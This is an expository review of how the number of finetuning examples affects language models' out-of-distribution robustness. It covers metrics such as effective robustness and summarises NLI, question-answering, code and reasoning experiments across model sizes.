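# How the amount of finetuning data affects the out-of-distribution robustness of language models

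## What is out-of-distribution robustness, and how is the effect of data quantity measured?

Out-of-distribution robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to stay accurate on inputs that differ from its training examples. For language models, the question usually comes up after finetuning. A developer first pretrains the model on a large general corpus, with no particular task in mind. Someone then finetunes it by training it further on labelled examples of one task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. New inputs from the same source as the finetuning examples are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a source that differs in topic, style, length, difficulty or label patterns are out-of-distribution (OOD).

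Labelled examples cost money, so anyone finetuning a model must decide how many to collect. Collecting more usually raises in-distribution (ID) accuracy. The effect on performance on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is less clear, and published answers conflict, partly because researchers have used "robustness" to mean two different quantities.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a distribution shift as any difference between $P_{tr}(X,Y)$, the joint distribution of inputs and correct labels in training, and $P_{te}(X,Y)$, the joint distribution at test time. This includes both unfamiliar words and familiar words that now go with different labels. The survey adds that no model can generalise to test data with no resemblance to its training data, and that a model can hardly handle every reasonable shift at once. A claim about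 robustness is therefore meaningful only relative to a particular shift.

### One task, four datasets

Natural language inference (NLI) is a good running example. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Suppose we finetune on SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Crowd workers saw a photo's caption, but not the photo, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one. The training set has 550,152 pairs, split almost equally among the three labels because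 every worker had to write one sentence of each kind.

SNLI's own held-out pairs are then the ID test. For OOD tests, researchers commonly turn to three other datasets:

- MultiNLI, from Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, follows almost the same recipe, but its premises come from ten genres, among them fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone calls.
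- MedNLI takes its premises from the medical-history sections of hospital notes. Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, had four clinicians write the hypotheses, which gave 14,049 pairs. In one of them the premise reports a chest X-ray with mild congestive heart failure and the hypothesis is that the patient complains of a cough. The answer is neutral, and it takes some medicine to see why.
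- HANS is a diagnostic set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated from templates to expose one bad habit: guessing "entailment" whenever the words of the hypothesis all appear in the premise. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a prediction of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment. Half the pairs support the word-overlap habit and half contradict it, so a model that relies only on that habit gets 50%. McCoy and colleagues tested four models finetuned or trained on MultiNLI, including BERT (a language model that Google released in 2018). All four were nearly perfect on the supporting half but mostly scored below 10% on the other half. An average over both halves would have looked like random guessing and hidden the models' consistent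 bias toward predicting entailment.

The datasets differ in what they shift. MedNLI is mostly a domain shift, in which the vocabulary and background knowledge change but the annotation scheme stays the same. HANS is a shortcut shift, where a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the finetuning data but not in general. Length and difficulty can also shift. In a standard example from sentiment analysis, a model finetuned on the single sentences of SST-2 has to extrapolate to IMDb reviews that are paragraphs long. MultiNLI shifts both genre and length. Its premises average 22.3 words, compared with 14.1 in SNLI, so a model's errors on it may come from the new genres or from the longer sentences.

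"OOD" here means outside the distribution of the finetuning data, though not necessarily outside that of the pretraining data. A modern model may well have been pretrained on the public test sets. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists such contamination, along with poor separation between ID and OOD tasks, as reasons to run experiments on artificial formal languages, where an experimenter can compute the distance between two tasks. However, results on these languages may not carry over to English.

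### Accuracy, gap and effective robustness

The simplest measure is OOD accuracy, the share of OOD test items that the model gets right. The next simplest is the ID-OOD gap, which is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy. This gap can be misleading. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) finetuned BERT on SNLI, and it got 90.4% on SNLI and 75.5% on MultiNLI, a gap of 14.9 points. When they finetuned it on MultiNLI instead, it got 84.0% on MultiNLI and 80.4% on SNLI, a gap of 3.6 points.

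It looks as if finetuning on MultiNLI gives a far more robust model. But the two test sets are not equally hard. BERT finetuned on SNLI itself reached 90.4% on SNLI, so the model from MultiNLI fell 10 points short of what the same architecture could do there. The corresponding shortfall for the SNLI model on MultiNLI is 8.5 points (84.0 minus 75.5). By that yardstick the ranking flips. (The figures themselves are history. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, found recent autoregressive models, which generate text token by token, substantially more robust than encoder models of BERT's type.)

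There is a second problem, which affects OOD accuracy too: models that do better on ID data tend to do better on OOD data as well. If a change to the training raises both, has the model become more robust or just better at the task? Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that separates the two. They worked with image classifiers, and called it effective robustness:

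$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = \text{acc}_{OOD}(f) - b(\text{acc}_{ID}(f))$$

Here $f$ is the model and $b$ is a baseline trend, a line fitted to the OOD accuracy of many ordinary models plotted against their ID accuracy. The line gives the OOD accuracy expected of an ordinary model at any ID accuracy. Effective robustness is how far a model's OOD accuracy is above that expectation, and it is negative when the model falls below. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, extended the method to language, using more than 350 question-answering models scored by F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) instead of accuracy. They fitted the baseline to fully finetuned models, which therefore have an effective robustness of about zero in aggregate.

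The measures can lead to different conclusions, as an invented example shows. The baseline is OOD = 0.9 × ID − 10, in percentage points, and the same pretrained model is finetuned separately on 1,000 examples (model A) and on 100,000 (model B).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning examples | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| ID accuracy | 80 | 90 |
| OOD accuracy | 66 | 72 |
| ID-OOD gap | 14 | 18 |
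| Baseline prediction | 0.9 × 80 − 10 = 62 | 0.9 × 90 − 10 = 71 |
| Effective robustness | +4 | +1 |

The extra data raised OOD accuracy by 6 points but lowered effective robustness. B is the better choice for deployment on the OOD inputs, but the last row is more useful for judging whether what the model learned from the extra data transfers as well as expected. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, a study of image models, that a model can have high effective robustness and still have low OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues similarly point out that an intervention could raise effective robustness while lowering both in-distribution and OOD accuracy, so they also report the change in OOD accuracy.

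### Fitting the baseline

The example used a straight line on raw percentages, which is easy to follow, but most studies don't do this. Accuracy can't go below 0 or above 100, but a straight line eventually does. At an ID accuracy of 10, for example, the invented baseline predicts an OOD accuracy of −1. A five-point gain also removes a larger share of the errors when accuracy is already high. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of them, while going from 90% to 95% removes half.

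The usual fix is to rescale both axes with a logit or probit transform before fitting the line. The logit of an accuracy $\alpha$, written as a fraction, is $\log(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$. It stretches the scale without limit near 0% and 100%, so the step from 50% to 55% has length 0.20, while the step from 90% to 95% has length 0.75. The probit, which is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative distribution function, has nearly the same effect. After fitting the line on the new scale, one converts its predictions back into percentages and subtracts as before.

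The main reason for rescaling is empirical. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated thousands of image models and found that rescaling made the linear trends much more precise, with $R^2$ above 0.99 for several pairs of datasets. It isn't clear, though, that the probit line reflects anything fundamental. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that two straight segments on the raw scale fit one set of ImageNet results almost equally well.

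A bigger worry is that there may be no trend to fit. Miller and colleagues found that, on tissue images from different hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracy ranging from about 50% to 95%. For language, *GLUE-X* (2022) reports a linear relation overall but an extremely weak one on two of its tasks, MRPC and QQP. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collects cases where better ID performance goes with worse OOD performance. When the points scatter like this, subtracting $b$ gives a number that depends mostly on which models were included in the fit.

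### Building a data-quantity experiment

In the SNLI example, the experimenter shuffles the training set once and takes the first 100 pairs, the first 1,000, the first 10,000 and so on. These subsamples are nested, meaning each contains all the smaller ones, so a difference in results between two sizes comes from the added pairs and not from a different draw. Repeating the procedure with new shuffles shows how much the results depend on which pairs are drawn.

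Each training-set size needs its own hyperparameters, which are settings such as learning rate and batch size chosen before training. Settings that suit 100,000 examples may be poor for 100, so without retuning, the comparison would partly measure how badly the settings fit. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) retuned at every subsample size in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*. For NLI, they tried every combination of three learning rates and two batch sizes, plus further random draws from the same grid, and kept the checkpoint with the best ID performance. Selecting on the OOD test set instead would leak information from data that is supposed to be unseen.

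The experimenter also runs several random seeds at each size, since BERT models with matching MultiNLI accuracy can differ widely on HANS from seed to seed. One OOD test set is not enough either. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tracked performance on several OOD test sets during finetuning and removed the part of each score that ID performance explained. Whether the remaining scores on two test sets rose together or moved in opposite directions depended strongly on the model.

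The last step is to compare models at equal ID accuracy. Training two models to exactly the same ID accuracy is hard, so Liu and colleagues interpolate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one finetuning method reaches 78 ID and 64 OOD with 1,000 examples, and 82 ID and 68 OOD with 3,000. A straight line between those points gives 66 OOD at 80 ID. If a second method needs 20,000 examples to reach 80 ID and gets 63 OOD there, the first method has higher sample efficiency (it needs fewer examples for a given ID accuracy) and is also more robust. In their experiments, higher sample efficiency often did not come with greater robustness.

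This design compares methods or models that need different amounts of data, which is not quite the same as varying the amount of data for one model. A single model's ID accuracy normally rises with the number of examples, so two sizes can't be matched on ID accuracy and the comparison needs an outside baseline. The baseline can't be a line fitted to the subsample runs, because that line would absorb any effect of data quantity and effective robustness would be near zero at every size.

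Results from image classification suggest the null hypothesis that the amount of training data does not change effective robustness. Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photos, and found that they all fell on the same line as models trained on the full set. Using less data lowered both in-distribution and OOD accuracy but did not change effective robustness. Those models were trained from scratch, whereas a pretrained language model may already have some skill on the OOD inputs before finetuning, so there is more reason to expect it to deviate from the line.

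### What else changes when the dataset shrinks

Training length is the most obvious confound. With a batch size of 32, ten passes over SNLI take about 172,000 update steps, while ten passes over 1,000 examples take about 320. A model that has changed so little from its pretrained state might behave differently for that reason alone. Holding the number of steps fixed doesn't solve the problem, because the small run would then go over each example about 5,500 times. The best option is to vary steps and examples separately and see which one matters.

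Label balance also varies with sample size. In a random sample of 30 SNLI pairs, each label's share typically differs from one third by 8 or 9 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 points in a sample of 1,000. Sampling the same number of pairs per label removes this imbalance.

Rare cases are harder to deal with because a small random subsample may omit them. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples in MultiNLI that support the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it, out of 392,702. A random subsample keeps that ratio on average, but one of 1,000 pairs should contain about five or six supporting examples and has roughly even odds of containing no contradicting ones. Omitting rare cases can also keep a model from learning a shortcut. Liu and colleagues note that the word "cat" spuriously predicts contradiction in SNLI, and that a model that never sees the word in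 finetuning can't learn the association. Whether the loss of rare cases is a confound depends on the question. For someone with a fixed labelling budget, it is part of the effect of having less data, but someone who wants to isolate the effect of quantity has to keep the coverage of rare cases constant by choosing examples deliberately instead of at random.

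## Does finetuning on fewer examples lower accuracy on shifted data?

Finetuning on fewer examples lowered OOD accuracy in most experiments, sometimes by a lot. The main exceptions are small models that stayed near chance on the shifted data however many examples they had, and factual question answering, where a few hundred examples worked better than a few thousand. These results are for plain OOD accuracy, and comparing models at equal ID accuracy can give different results.

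### Curves from 2025 and 2026

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) finetuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on different amounts of data from a synthetic task called Atom-Task. The model gets a string of symbols and a list of operations, such as reversing the string or removing duplicates, and has to apply them in order. Each finetuning example had three operations and showed every intermediate result. The OOD tests had longer lists of operations. The full finetuning set had about 1,660 examples, and Liang and colleagues also finetuned on 10%, 20% and 50% of it. The accuracies below are averages over three seeds.

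| Finetuning examples | 3 operations (ID) | 5 operations (OOD) | 7 operations (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 166 | 91.9% | 78.0% | 58.7% |
| about 332 | 95.3% | 84.3% | 65.9% |
| about 830 | 98.1% | 91.4% | 80.4% |
| about 1,660 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% |

Halving the finetuning set to 830 examples lowered in-distribution accuracy by about one point but lowered accuracy on problems with seven operations by more than eight points. Someone who looked only at the in-distribution test would probably conclude that the smaller set was enough.

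The number of operations in each example also matters. When finetuned on 5,000 examples with one operation each, the same model got only 36.3% on examples with seven operations, far below what it got after finetuning on 166 examples with three operations.

Liang and colleagues also derive a bound on the error for a task with $T$ steps when the training data has $n$ examples of each step. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

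$$\text{error on the long task} \;\lesssim\; k\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i^{*} + \sqrt{T/n}\right]$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens the model writes per step and $R_i^{*}$ is the error on step $i$ of the best predictor the model class contains. Only the square-root term depends on the amount of data. Cutting $n$ to a quarter doubles it, and the increase is larger for longer chains. This fits the table, but only loosely. It is an upper limit on the error and not a forecast for Qwen3-4B, and Liang and colleagues themselves claim no more than qualitative agreement.

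Code models show a similar pattern over a wider range of finetuning set sizes. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) covers six models, finetuned on sets from a quarter to three times the nominal size of 30,087 samples. They were tested on HumanEval, a collection of programming problems, with and without perturbations to the wording or code. At a quarter or half of the nominal size, all six models were less accurate, and the perturbations reduced their accuracy by more. Doubling the nominal size shrank that reduction by 25–35% on average in four of the six models, with little change in accuracy on clean problems. However, 60% of the finetuning samples were also perturbed, so the perturbed test is only partly OOD.

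*In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a smaller result for a model that takes images as well as text. The model plans routes on grid maps and is then trained on 10, 100 or 1,000 additional maps with more complicated directions. In the runs based on A*, a standard path-search algorithm, accuracy generally rose with the number of extra maps. Training on ten extra maps did not reliably improve on the starting model.

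For factual recall, by contrast, more finetuning data seems to help only up to a point. Ye, Yang and colleagues (*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, 2025) finetuned five LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory. The finetuning questions covered ten location-related topics, and the OOD questions fourteen others. The LLaMA-3 models' performance improved from 60 examples to 240 and then declined, whichever facts the finetuning set contained. The LLaMA-2 models peaked at other sizes but also declined afterwards. Models finetuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than models finetuned on 240.

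Ye and colleagues plot both ID and OOD accuracy but give numbers only for the ID declines, so the size of the OOD decline is less certain. They do report that the choice of facts affected OOD accuracy at 1,920 examples. On OOD topics, LLaMA-3-8B averaged 46.2% after finetuning on facts that the pretrained model never got right, and 53.7% after finetuning on facts it got right between a quarter and half of the time. A large set of poorly chosen facts could easily do worse than a small set of better ones.

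The effect of more examples is also hard to separate from the effect of longer training in this experiment. Each model made one pass over its data in batches of eight, so 60 examples meant about 8 updates and 1,920 examples meant 240 updates. The rise in accuracy up to 240 examples could be partly due to the models getting enough updates to learn the answer format.

*LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a paper on finetuning small models for decision tasks, reports a second case of more data doing harm. Adding more short texts and no long ones to the finetuning data reduced the number of correct answers on long items from 23 to 17. A difference of six items is weak evidence, but the direction is the opposite of the Atom-Task curve.

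### Between 2 and 128 examples

Older work covers much smaller finetuning sets. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) responded to claims that finetuning generalises worse than in-context learning, in which the labelled examples go into the prompt and the model's weights don't change. They objected that the comparisons behind these claims varied the size of the model as well as the method. One compared prompted GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with finetuned models about 500 times smaller.

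So they gave both methods the same models and the same number of examples. The models were seven sizes of OPT, a family from Meta that runs from 125 million to 30 billion parameters in these experiments, all pretrained on the same data. They used three datasets for finetuning:

- MultiNLI with the neutral pairs removed, tested OOD on the part of HANS where all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise.
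- RTE, an older entailment dataset with two labels, tested on the same part of HANS.
- QQP, pairs of questions from the website Quora that may or may not be duplicates, tested on PAWS-QQP, whose pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

For each dataset, the researchers drew 2, 16, 32, 64 or 128 examples, with equal numbers per label, and repeated the draw ten times. They finetuned with a "pattern", adding a question mark to each input and training the model to continue with "Yes" or "No". This reuses the output layer from pretraining, whereas ordinary finetuning of a classifier adds a new layer with random weights.

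The main comparison used 16 examples. With in-context learning, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 61.7% on RTE and 60.5% on HANS. With MultiNLI examples in the prompt, it averaged 71.4% on MultiNLI and 56.7% on HANS, where chance is 50%. How finetuning compares depends on which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) one keeps. The table gives finetuning's lead over in-context learning on HANS, in percentage points, for models of equal size.

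| OPT model | RTE, checkpoint with best ID score | RTE, checkpoint with best OOD score | MultiNLI, checkpoint with best ID score | MultiNLI, checkpoint with best OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | +2 | +3 | +1 | +5 |
| 2.7B | +3 | +11 | +1 | +4 |
| 6.7B | +12 | +15 | +9 | +12 |
| 13B | +11 | +14 | +8 | +11 |
| 30B | −2 | +6 | 0 | +10 |

Adding these margins to the in-context scores gives the finetuned 30B model about 57–59% on HANS when the checkpoint is chosen by ID score, and 66–67% when it is chosen by OOD score. Choosing by ID score therefore missed checkpoints from training that did better on HANS.

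Picking by OOD score uses the test data, so those figures are optimistic. Mosbach and colleagues argue that this is fairly easy to fix. In runs of the 13B model, accuracy on 50 random OOD examples correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the full OOD set over the course of training. This is useful if one has 50 labelled OOD examples, but that is three times the size of the finetuning set, and training on them might work better.

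When Mosbach and colleagues raised the number of examples towards 128, the smallest models improved on ID data while their HANS accuracy stayed low. The larger models improved on both, whether the checkpoint was chosen by ID or OOD score. The paper plots individual runs without giving an average for each size, so the plots show the direction of the trends but not how steep they are. The same pattern appeared on RTE with Pythia, another model family, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The dependence on model size may also explain a conflicting result from 2021, when Utama and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large, with about 350 million parameters, relied more on word overlap when it had more finetuning examples.

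The QQP runs provide little evidence about how data quantity affects robustness. With 16 examples, only 10 of 70 finetuned models did better on QQP itself than always giving the most common answer, so the models had hardly any in-distribution skill that could transfer.

The runs with more data were also longer. Every model made 40 passes over its examples in batches of up to 32, so a run on 16 examples ended after at most 40 updates, while a run on 128 had 160. In some runs of the 13B model on 128 examples, OOD accuracy changed dramatically after about 75 updates, which is more than a run on 16 or 32 examples had in total. Some of the apparent benefit of more data may therefore come from longer training.

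None of this shows that finetuning on a large set beats prompting on OOD data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, summarises results on the BOSS benchmark that suggest the opposite. Finetuning on the full dataset was generally better on ID examples, while in-context learning was generally better on OOD ones. Mosbach and colleagues made a different comparison, giving both methods the same very small number of examples.

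### From hundreds of examples to hundreds of thousands

*The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) tested a larger range of finetuning set sizes on Winograd schemas, in which the model has to decide what a pronoun refers to. In "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", "he" is the son, but if "heavy" is changed to "weak", "he" is the man. Abdou and colleagues altered 285 such examples in seven ways that leave the answer unchanged, for instance by changing the tense, swapping names or inserting a relative clause.

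They then finetuned RoBERTa on the five training sets of WinoGrande, a crowdsourced collection of similar problems, and tested it on the altered sentences:

- With 160 or 640 examples, accuracy was near chance.
- With 2,558, it was far above that of RoBERTa without finetuning, which averaged 64.3%.
- With 10,234 and 40,398, it rose further, but by less each time.

For comparison, an already available RoBERTa model finetuned on the largest set averaged 87.6% on the altered sentences, and humans averaged 94.4%.

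Finetuning on 640 examples gave a worse result than no finetuning at all. This probably reflects the finetuning method more than robustness. Abdou and colleagues attribute it to the classification layer, which the two smallest sets were too small to train. Without finetuning, they had scored RoBERTa by the probability it gave to each candidate word, which needs no such layer. Mosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the pretrained output layer, and their larger models could get above chance on HANS with 16 examples. The minimum number of examples therefore depends on the finetuning method.

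Even the model finetuned on the largest set was weakest on sentences in the passive voice, at 83.6%. Only about 5% of the WinoGrande sentences are passive, so a set of 160 would contain about eight.

In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) finetuned BERT-base on random subsets of MultiNLI, from 10% upward in steps of 10%, with five seeds. Even the smallest subset had about 39,000 examples. At every size, the model predicted "entailment" for most HANS pairs. Using less data did not lower HANS accuracy much, because accuracy was already low with the full training set.

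This result is probably specific to a weak model. On the full dataset, BERT-base got 54.0% on HANS with one training program and 69% with another, while RoBERTa-large got 80% and 82%. Bhargava and colleagues also found that longer finetuning improved HANS accuracy while barely changing MultiNLI accuracy in the larger models. This makes the training-length confound in the OPT experiments more worrying.

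In a side experiment, they trained RoBERTa-large with adapters, which are small trainable layers added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. They used 1,024 MultiNLI examples, chosen either at random or to be diverse. The random subset gave 80.7% accuracy on MultiNLI and 67.8% on HANS, while the diverse subset did better on MultiNLI (85%) but worse on HANS (57.5%). Training the same setup on all 393,000 examples gave 90.4% on MultiNLI and 75.9% on HANS, where chance is 50%. Using only 1,024 examples therefore lowered HANS accuracy by 8.1 points with the random subset and 18.4 points with the diverse one.

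Bhargava and colleagues found one case where a smaller training set was better. RoBERTa-large did well on both MultiNLI and HANS after training on roughly the hardest quarter of the data, but lost its HANS accuracy when they added another 13%. However, they had ranked the examples from easiest to hardest, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, and they found no such subset for BERT-base. Other attempts to filter data have harmed OOD accuracy.

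### Does OOD accuracy fall faster than ID accuracy?

The table shows how results changed as the finetuning set shrank. The last column compares the drops in percentage points, except for the code models, where it refers to the drop from clean to perturbed problems.

| Experiment | Models | OOD test | Range of set sizes | OOD accuracy with less data | Faster than ID? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Longer chains of operations | 1,660 to 166 | Fell | Yes |
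| *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* | Six code models | Perturbed programming problems | 30,087 to about 7,500 | Fell | Yes |
| Ye and colleagues | LLaMA-3, 8B and 70B | Questions on other topics | 1,920 to 60 | Best at about 240 | Unclear |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Larger OPT models | HANS | 128 to 16 | Fell | No clear pattern |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Smallest OPT models | HANS | 128 to 16 | Stayed low | No |
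| Abdou and colleagues | RoBERTa | Altered Winograd sentences | 40,398 to 160 | Fell to near chance | No ID curve |
| Bhargava and colleagues | BERT-base | HANS | 393,000 to 39,000 | Stayed near chance | No |
| Bhargava and colleagues | RoBERTa-large with adapters | HANS | 393,000 to 1,024 | Fell | Only with the diverse subset |

In the Atom-Task experiment, cutting the finetuning set to a tenth of its full size lowered accuracy by 7.4 points on the in-distribution test, 17.7 points on problems with five operations and 30.1 points on problems with seven. In the adapter experiment, finetuning on the random subset instead of the full data lowered accuracy by 9.7 points on MultiNLI and 8.1 points on HANS. Using the diverse subset lowered it by 5.4 points on MultiNLI and 18.4 points on HANS. The full-data scores used to calculate these differences come from a single run.

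OOD accuracy falls faster than ID accuracy in percentage points, but the ID error rate grows by a larger factor. On Atom-Task, the ID error rate rose about twelvefold, from 0.7% to 8.1%, while the OOD error rate on seven operations rose less than fourfold, from 11.1% to 41.3%. ID errors were so rare at first that even a twelvefold increase lowered accuracy by only 7.4 points, compared with 30.2 points on seven operations.

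Part of the drop in accuracy on longer chains also comes from compounding, since seven operations give more chances for a mistake than three. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step, the ID accuracy of 91.9% would imply 97.2% per step and about 82% on seven operations. The actual figure was 58.7%, some 23 points lower. With the full set, the same calculation gives 98% and the actual figure was 88.9%, a much smaller gap. Having less data therefore hurt accuracy on the longer chains by more than compounding can explain.

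The OPT results show no simple relationship between the amount of finetuning data and robustness. In most runs of the three largest models finetuned on 16 MultiNLI examples, HANS accuracy matched or exceeded ID accuracy, at least at the checkpoints with the best OOD score. For the smallest models, finetuning on more examples widened the gap between ID and HANS accuracy because only ID accuracy rose.

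## At the same in-distribution accuracy, is a model finetuned on fewer examples more robust?

At the same in-distribution accuracy, models finetuned on fewer examples are sometimes more robust, but less often than early results suggested. In question answering, two GPT-style models became less robust as their finetuning sets grew from 16 to 1,024 examples. In sentiment analysis and natural language inference, one method that needs less data was more robust on average, but only while the finetuning set was very small. These results are for effective robustness, so they don't mean the models finetuned on less data had higher out-of-distribution accuracy.

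We might expect a model finetuned on fewer examples to be more robust, because models learn a dataset's quirks from its examples. A model that has seen fewer examples should depend on those quirks less, and a zero-shot model, which has seen none, should depend on them least.

### The evidence from image classifiers

The idea comes largely from results with CLIP, an image classifier that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from images paired with text, so it can sort photos into named classes without finetuning. Used this way, it had far higher effective robustness than almost any other model on variants of ImageNet, a large photo-classification dataset. It lost this advantage after researchers trained a new output layer for it on ImageNet's own examples.

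Andreassen and colleagues looked at what happens in between. They took image models pretrained on large collections, finetuned them on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, and measured ID and OOD accuracy after every pass through the data. For CIFAR-10, the OOD test was CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect the same kind of photos by the same procedure. Their baseline was

$$\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{OOD}) = 0.8318 \cdot \text{logit}(\text{acc}_{ID}) - 0.4736$$

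An ordinary model with 90% in-distribution (ID) accuracy should get about 79.5% on CIFAR-10.1, and one with 95% should get about 87.8%. During finetuning, pretrained models scored higher on CIFAR-10.1 than expected from their ID accuracy. This advantage grew to a peak, then gradually disappeared by the end of finetuning. Models trained from scratch never scored much higher than expected.

OOD accuracy rose throughout training, but more slowly than the baseline predicts, so accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 was still highest at the end.

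One model finetuned on ImageNet ended with no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a re-collected test set, but kept some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, which differ more from ordinary photos. CLIP's training on text doesn't seem to be necessary for effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues matched the classes of a purely visual model to ImageNet's classes and used it without finetuning. It had the same effective robustness as CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about 5% lower.

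Models above the baseline also make different mistakes. About 4.8% of the ImageNet test images were misclassified by every ordinary model in the comparison. A pretrained model whose finetuning was stopped when its effective robustness peaked classified 237 of these images correctly, about a tenth. Andreassen and colleagues examined all 237 and saw no pattern.

They tried several ways to keep the advantage at high ID accuracy, and none worked. One was to mix pretraining images into the finetuning data. This kept the model's accuracy on its pretraining task at 63% instead of 39%, but did not increase its effective robustness. Forgetting the pretraining task is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the lost advantage.

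The main experiments varied the length of finetuning, not the number of examples. Andreassen and colleagues also finetuned on small sets of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, but they varied the difficulty of the images. Harder images gave a higher peak and lower final accuracy than random ones. Taori and colleagues had earlier found that training on random subsamples of ImageNet left effective robustness unchanged, but their models had no other pretraining. Applying the results for shorter finetuning to smaller finetuning sets is therefore an inference. It's reasonable because small sets usually mean short runs, but it needs a separate test.

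### Question answering

Awadalla and colleagues ran the largest such comparison for language models. Their ID dataset was SQuAD, in which the model reads a Wikipedia paragraph and answers a question about it. They compared more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets. The other datasets use sources such as news articles, Reddit posts, medical articles and school science textbooks.

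For most finetuned models, the SQuAD score was enough to predict the average OOD score. The usual way to finetune for this task is to add a layer that marks where the answer begins and ends in the paragraph. Models finetuned this way followed a single trend whatever their architecture, and their size was not strongly related to effective robustness. Finetuning only a small share of the parameters, with LoRA or adapters, made no noticeable difference. Neither did two existing training methods designed to improve robustness.

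Zero-shot models were well above that trend, and so were models using in-context learning with one or four SQuAD examples. The best finetuned model beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but their average OOD scores were similar.

To see what the number of examples does, Awadalla and colleagues also finetuned some models on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples, doubling the number each time and drawing each set three times. The results depended on the method:

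- Models with the added answer-marking layer stayed close to the trend for full finetuning, even with very few examples.
- Models finetuned with a prompt, which generate the answer as text and need no new layer, were above the trend.

Seeing fewer examples does not seem to be enough by itself to make a model more robust, since the models with the new layer were not above the trend. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that finetuning with a prompt preserves some of the zero-shot model's robustness because it reuses the existing weights to produce answers.

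GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B, which each have more than a billion parameters, show the clearest sign that the number of examples affects robustness. They had the highest effective robustness of the models finetuned on small sets with a prompt, and it fell as the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024. This fits the pattern in image classification, where models get closer to the ordinary trend the more they are finetuned.

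However, the models' SQuAD scores rose with the number of examples, so the result depends on having the right baseline at every score. The baseline comes from fully finetuned models, which tend to have high SQuAD scores, so it may be less reliable for a model finetuned on 16 examples. Every run of these two models also made ten passes over its data, so the models trained 64 times as much on the largest finetuning set as on the smallest. The decline could come from longer training, as in the image models, rather than from the number of different examples.

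The pattern also varied by dataset. On SearchQA, which pairs *Jeopardy!* questions with text from web searches, GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT model were the only zero-shot or in-context models with an advantage. On DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic, scores rose quickly once finetuned models passed 70 F1 on SQuAD. Full finetuning therefore helped more on DROP than the results from small finetuning sets would suggest.

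### Three ways to need less data

Liu and colleagues asked whether the pattern holds beyond question answering and image classification. They used 14 datasets: three for NLI (MultiNLI, SNLI and MedNLI), three for sentiment analysis (IMDb, SST-2 and Amazon reviews of films and television) and eight for question answering. They also used HANS as a diagnostic test for NLI.

They then made three changes that should improve sample efficiency: finetuning with a prompt instead of a new output layer, using a larger model, and using a model pretrained on more text. All three did improve it, but the effect on average robustness at equal ID performance was mixed:

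| Change | NLI | Sentiment analysis | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning with a prompt | Higher, up to about 1,000 examples | Higher, up to about 130 examples | Not tested |
| Larger model | Little change | Higher | Little change |
| More pretraining data | Higher | Higher | Little change |

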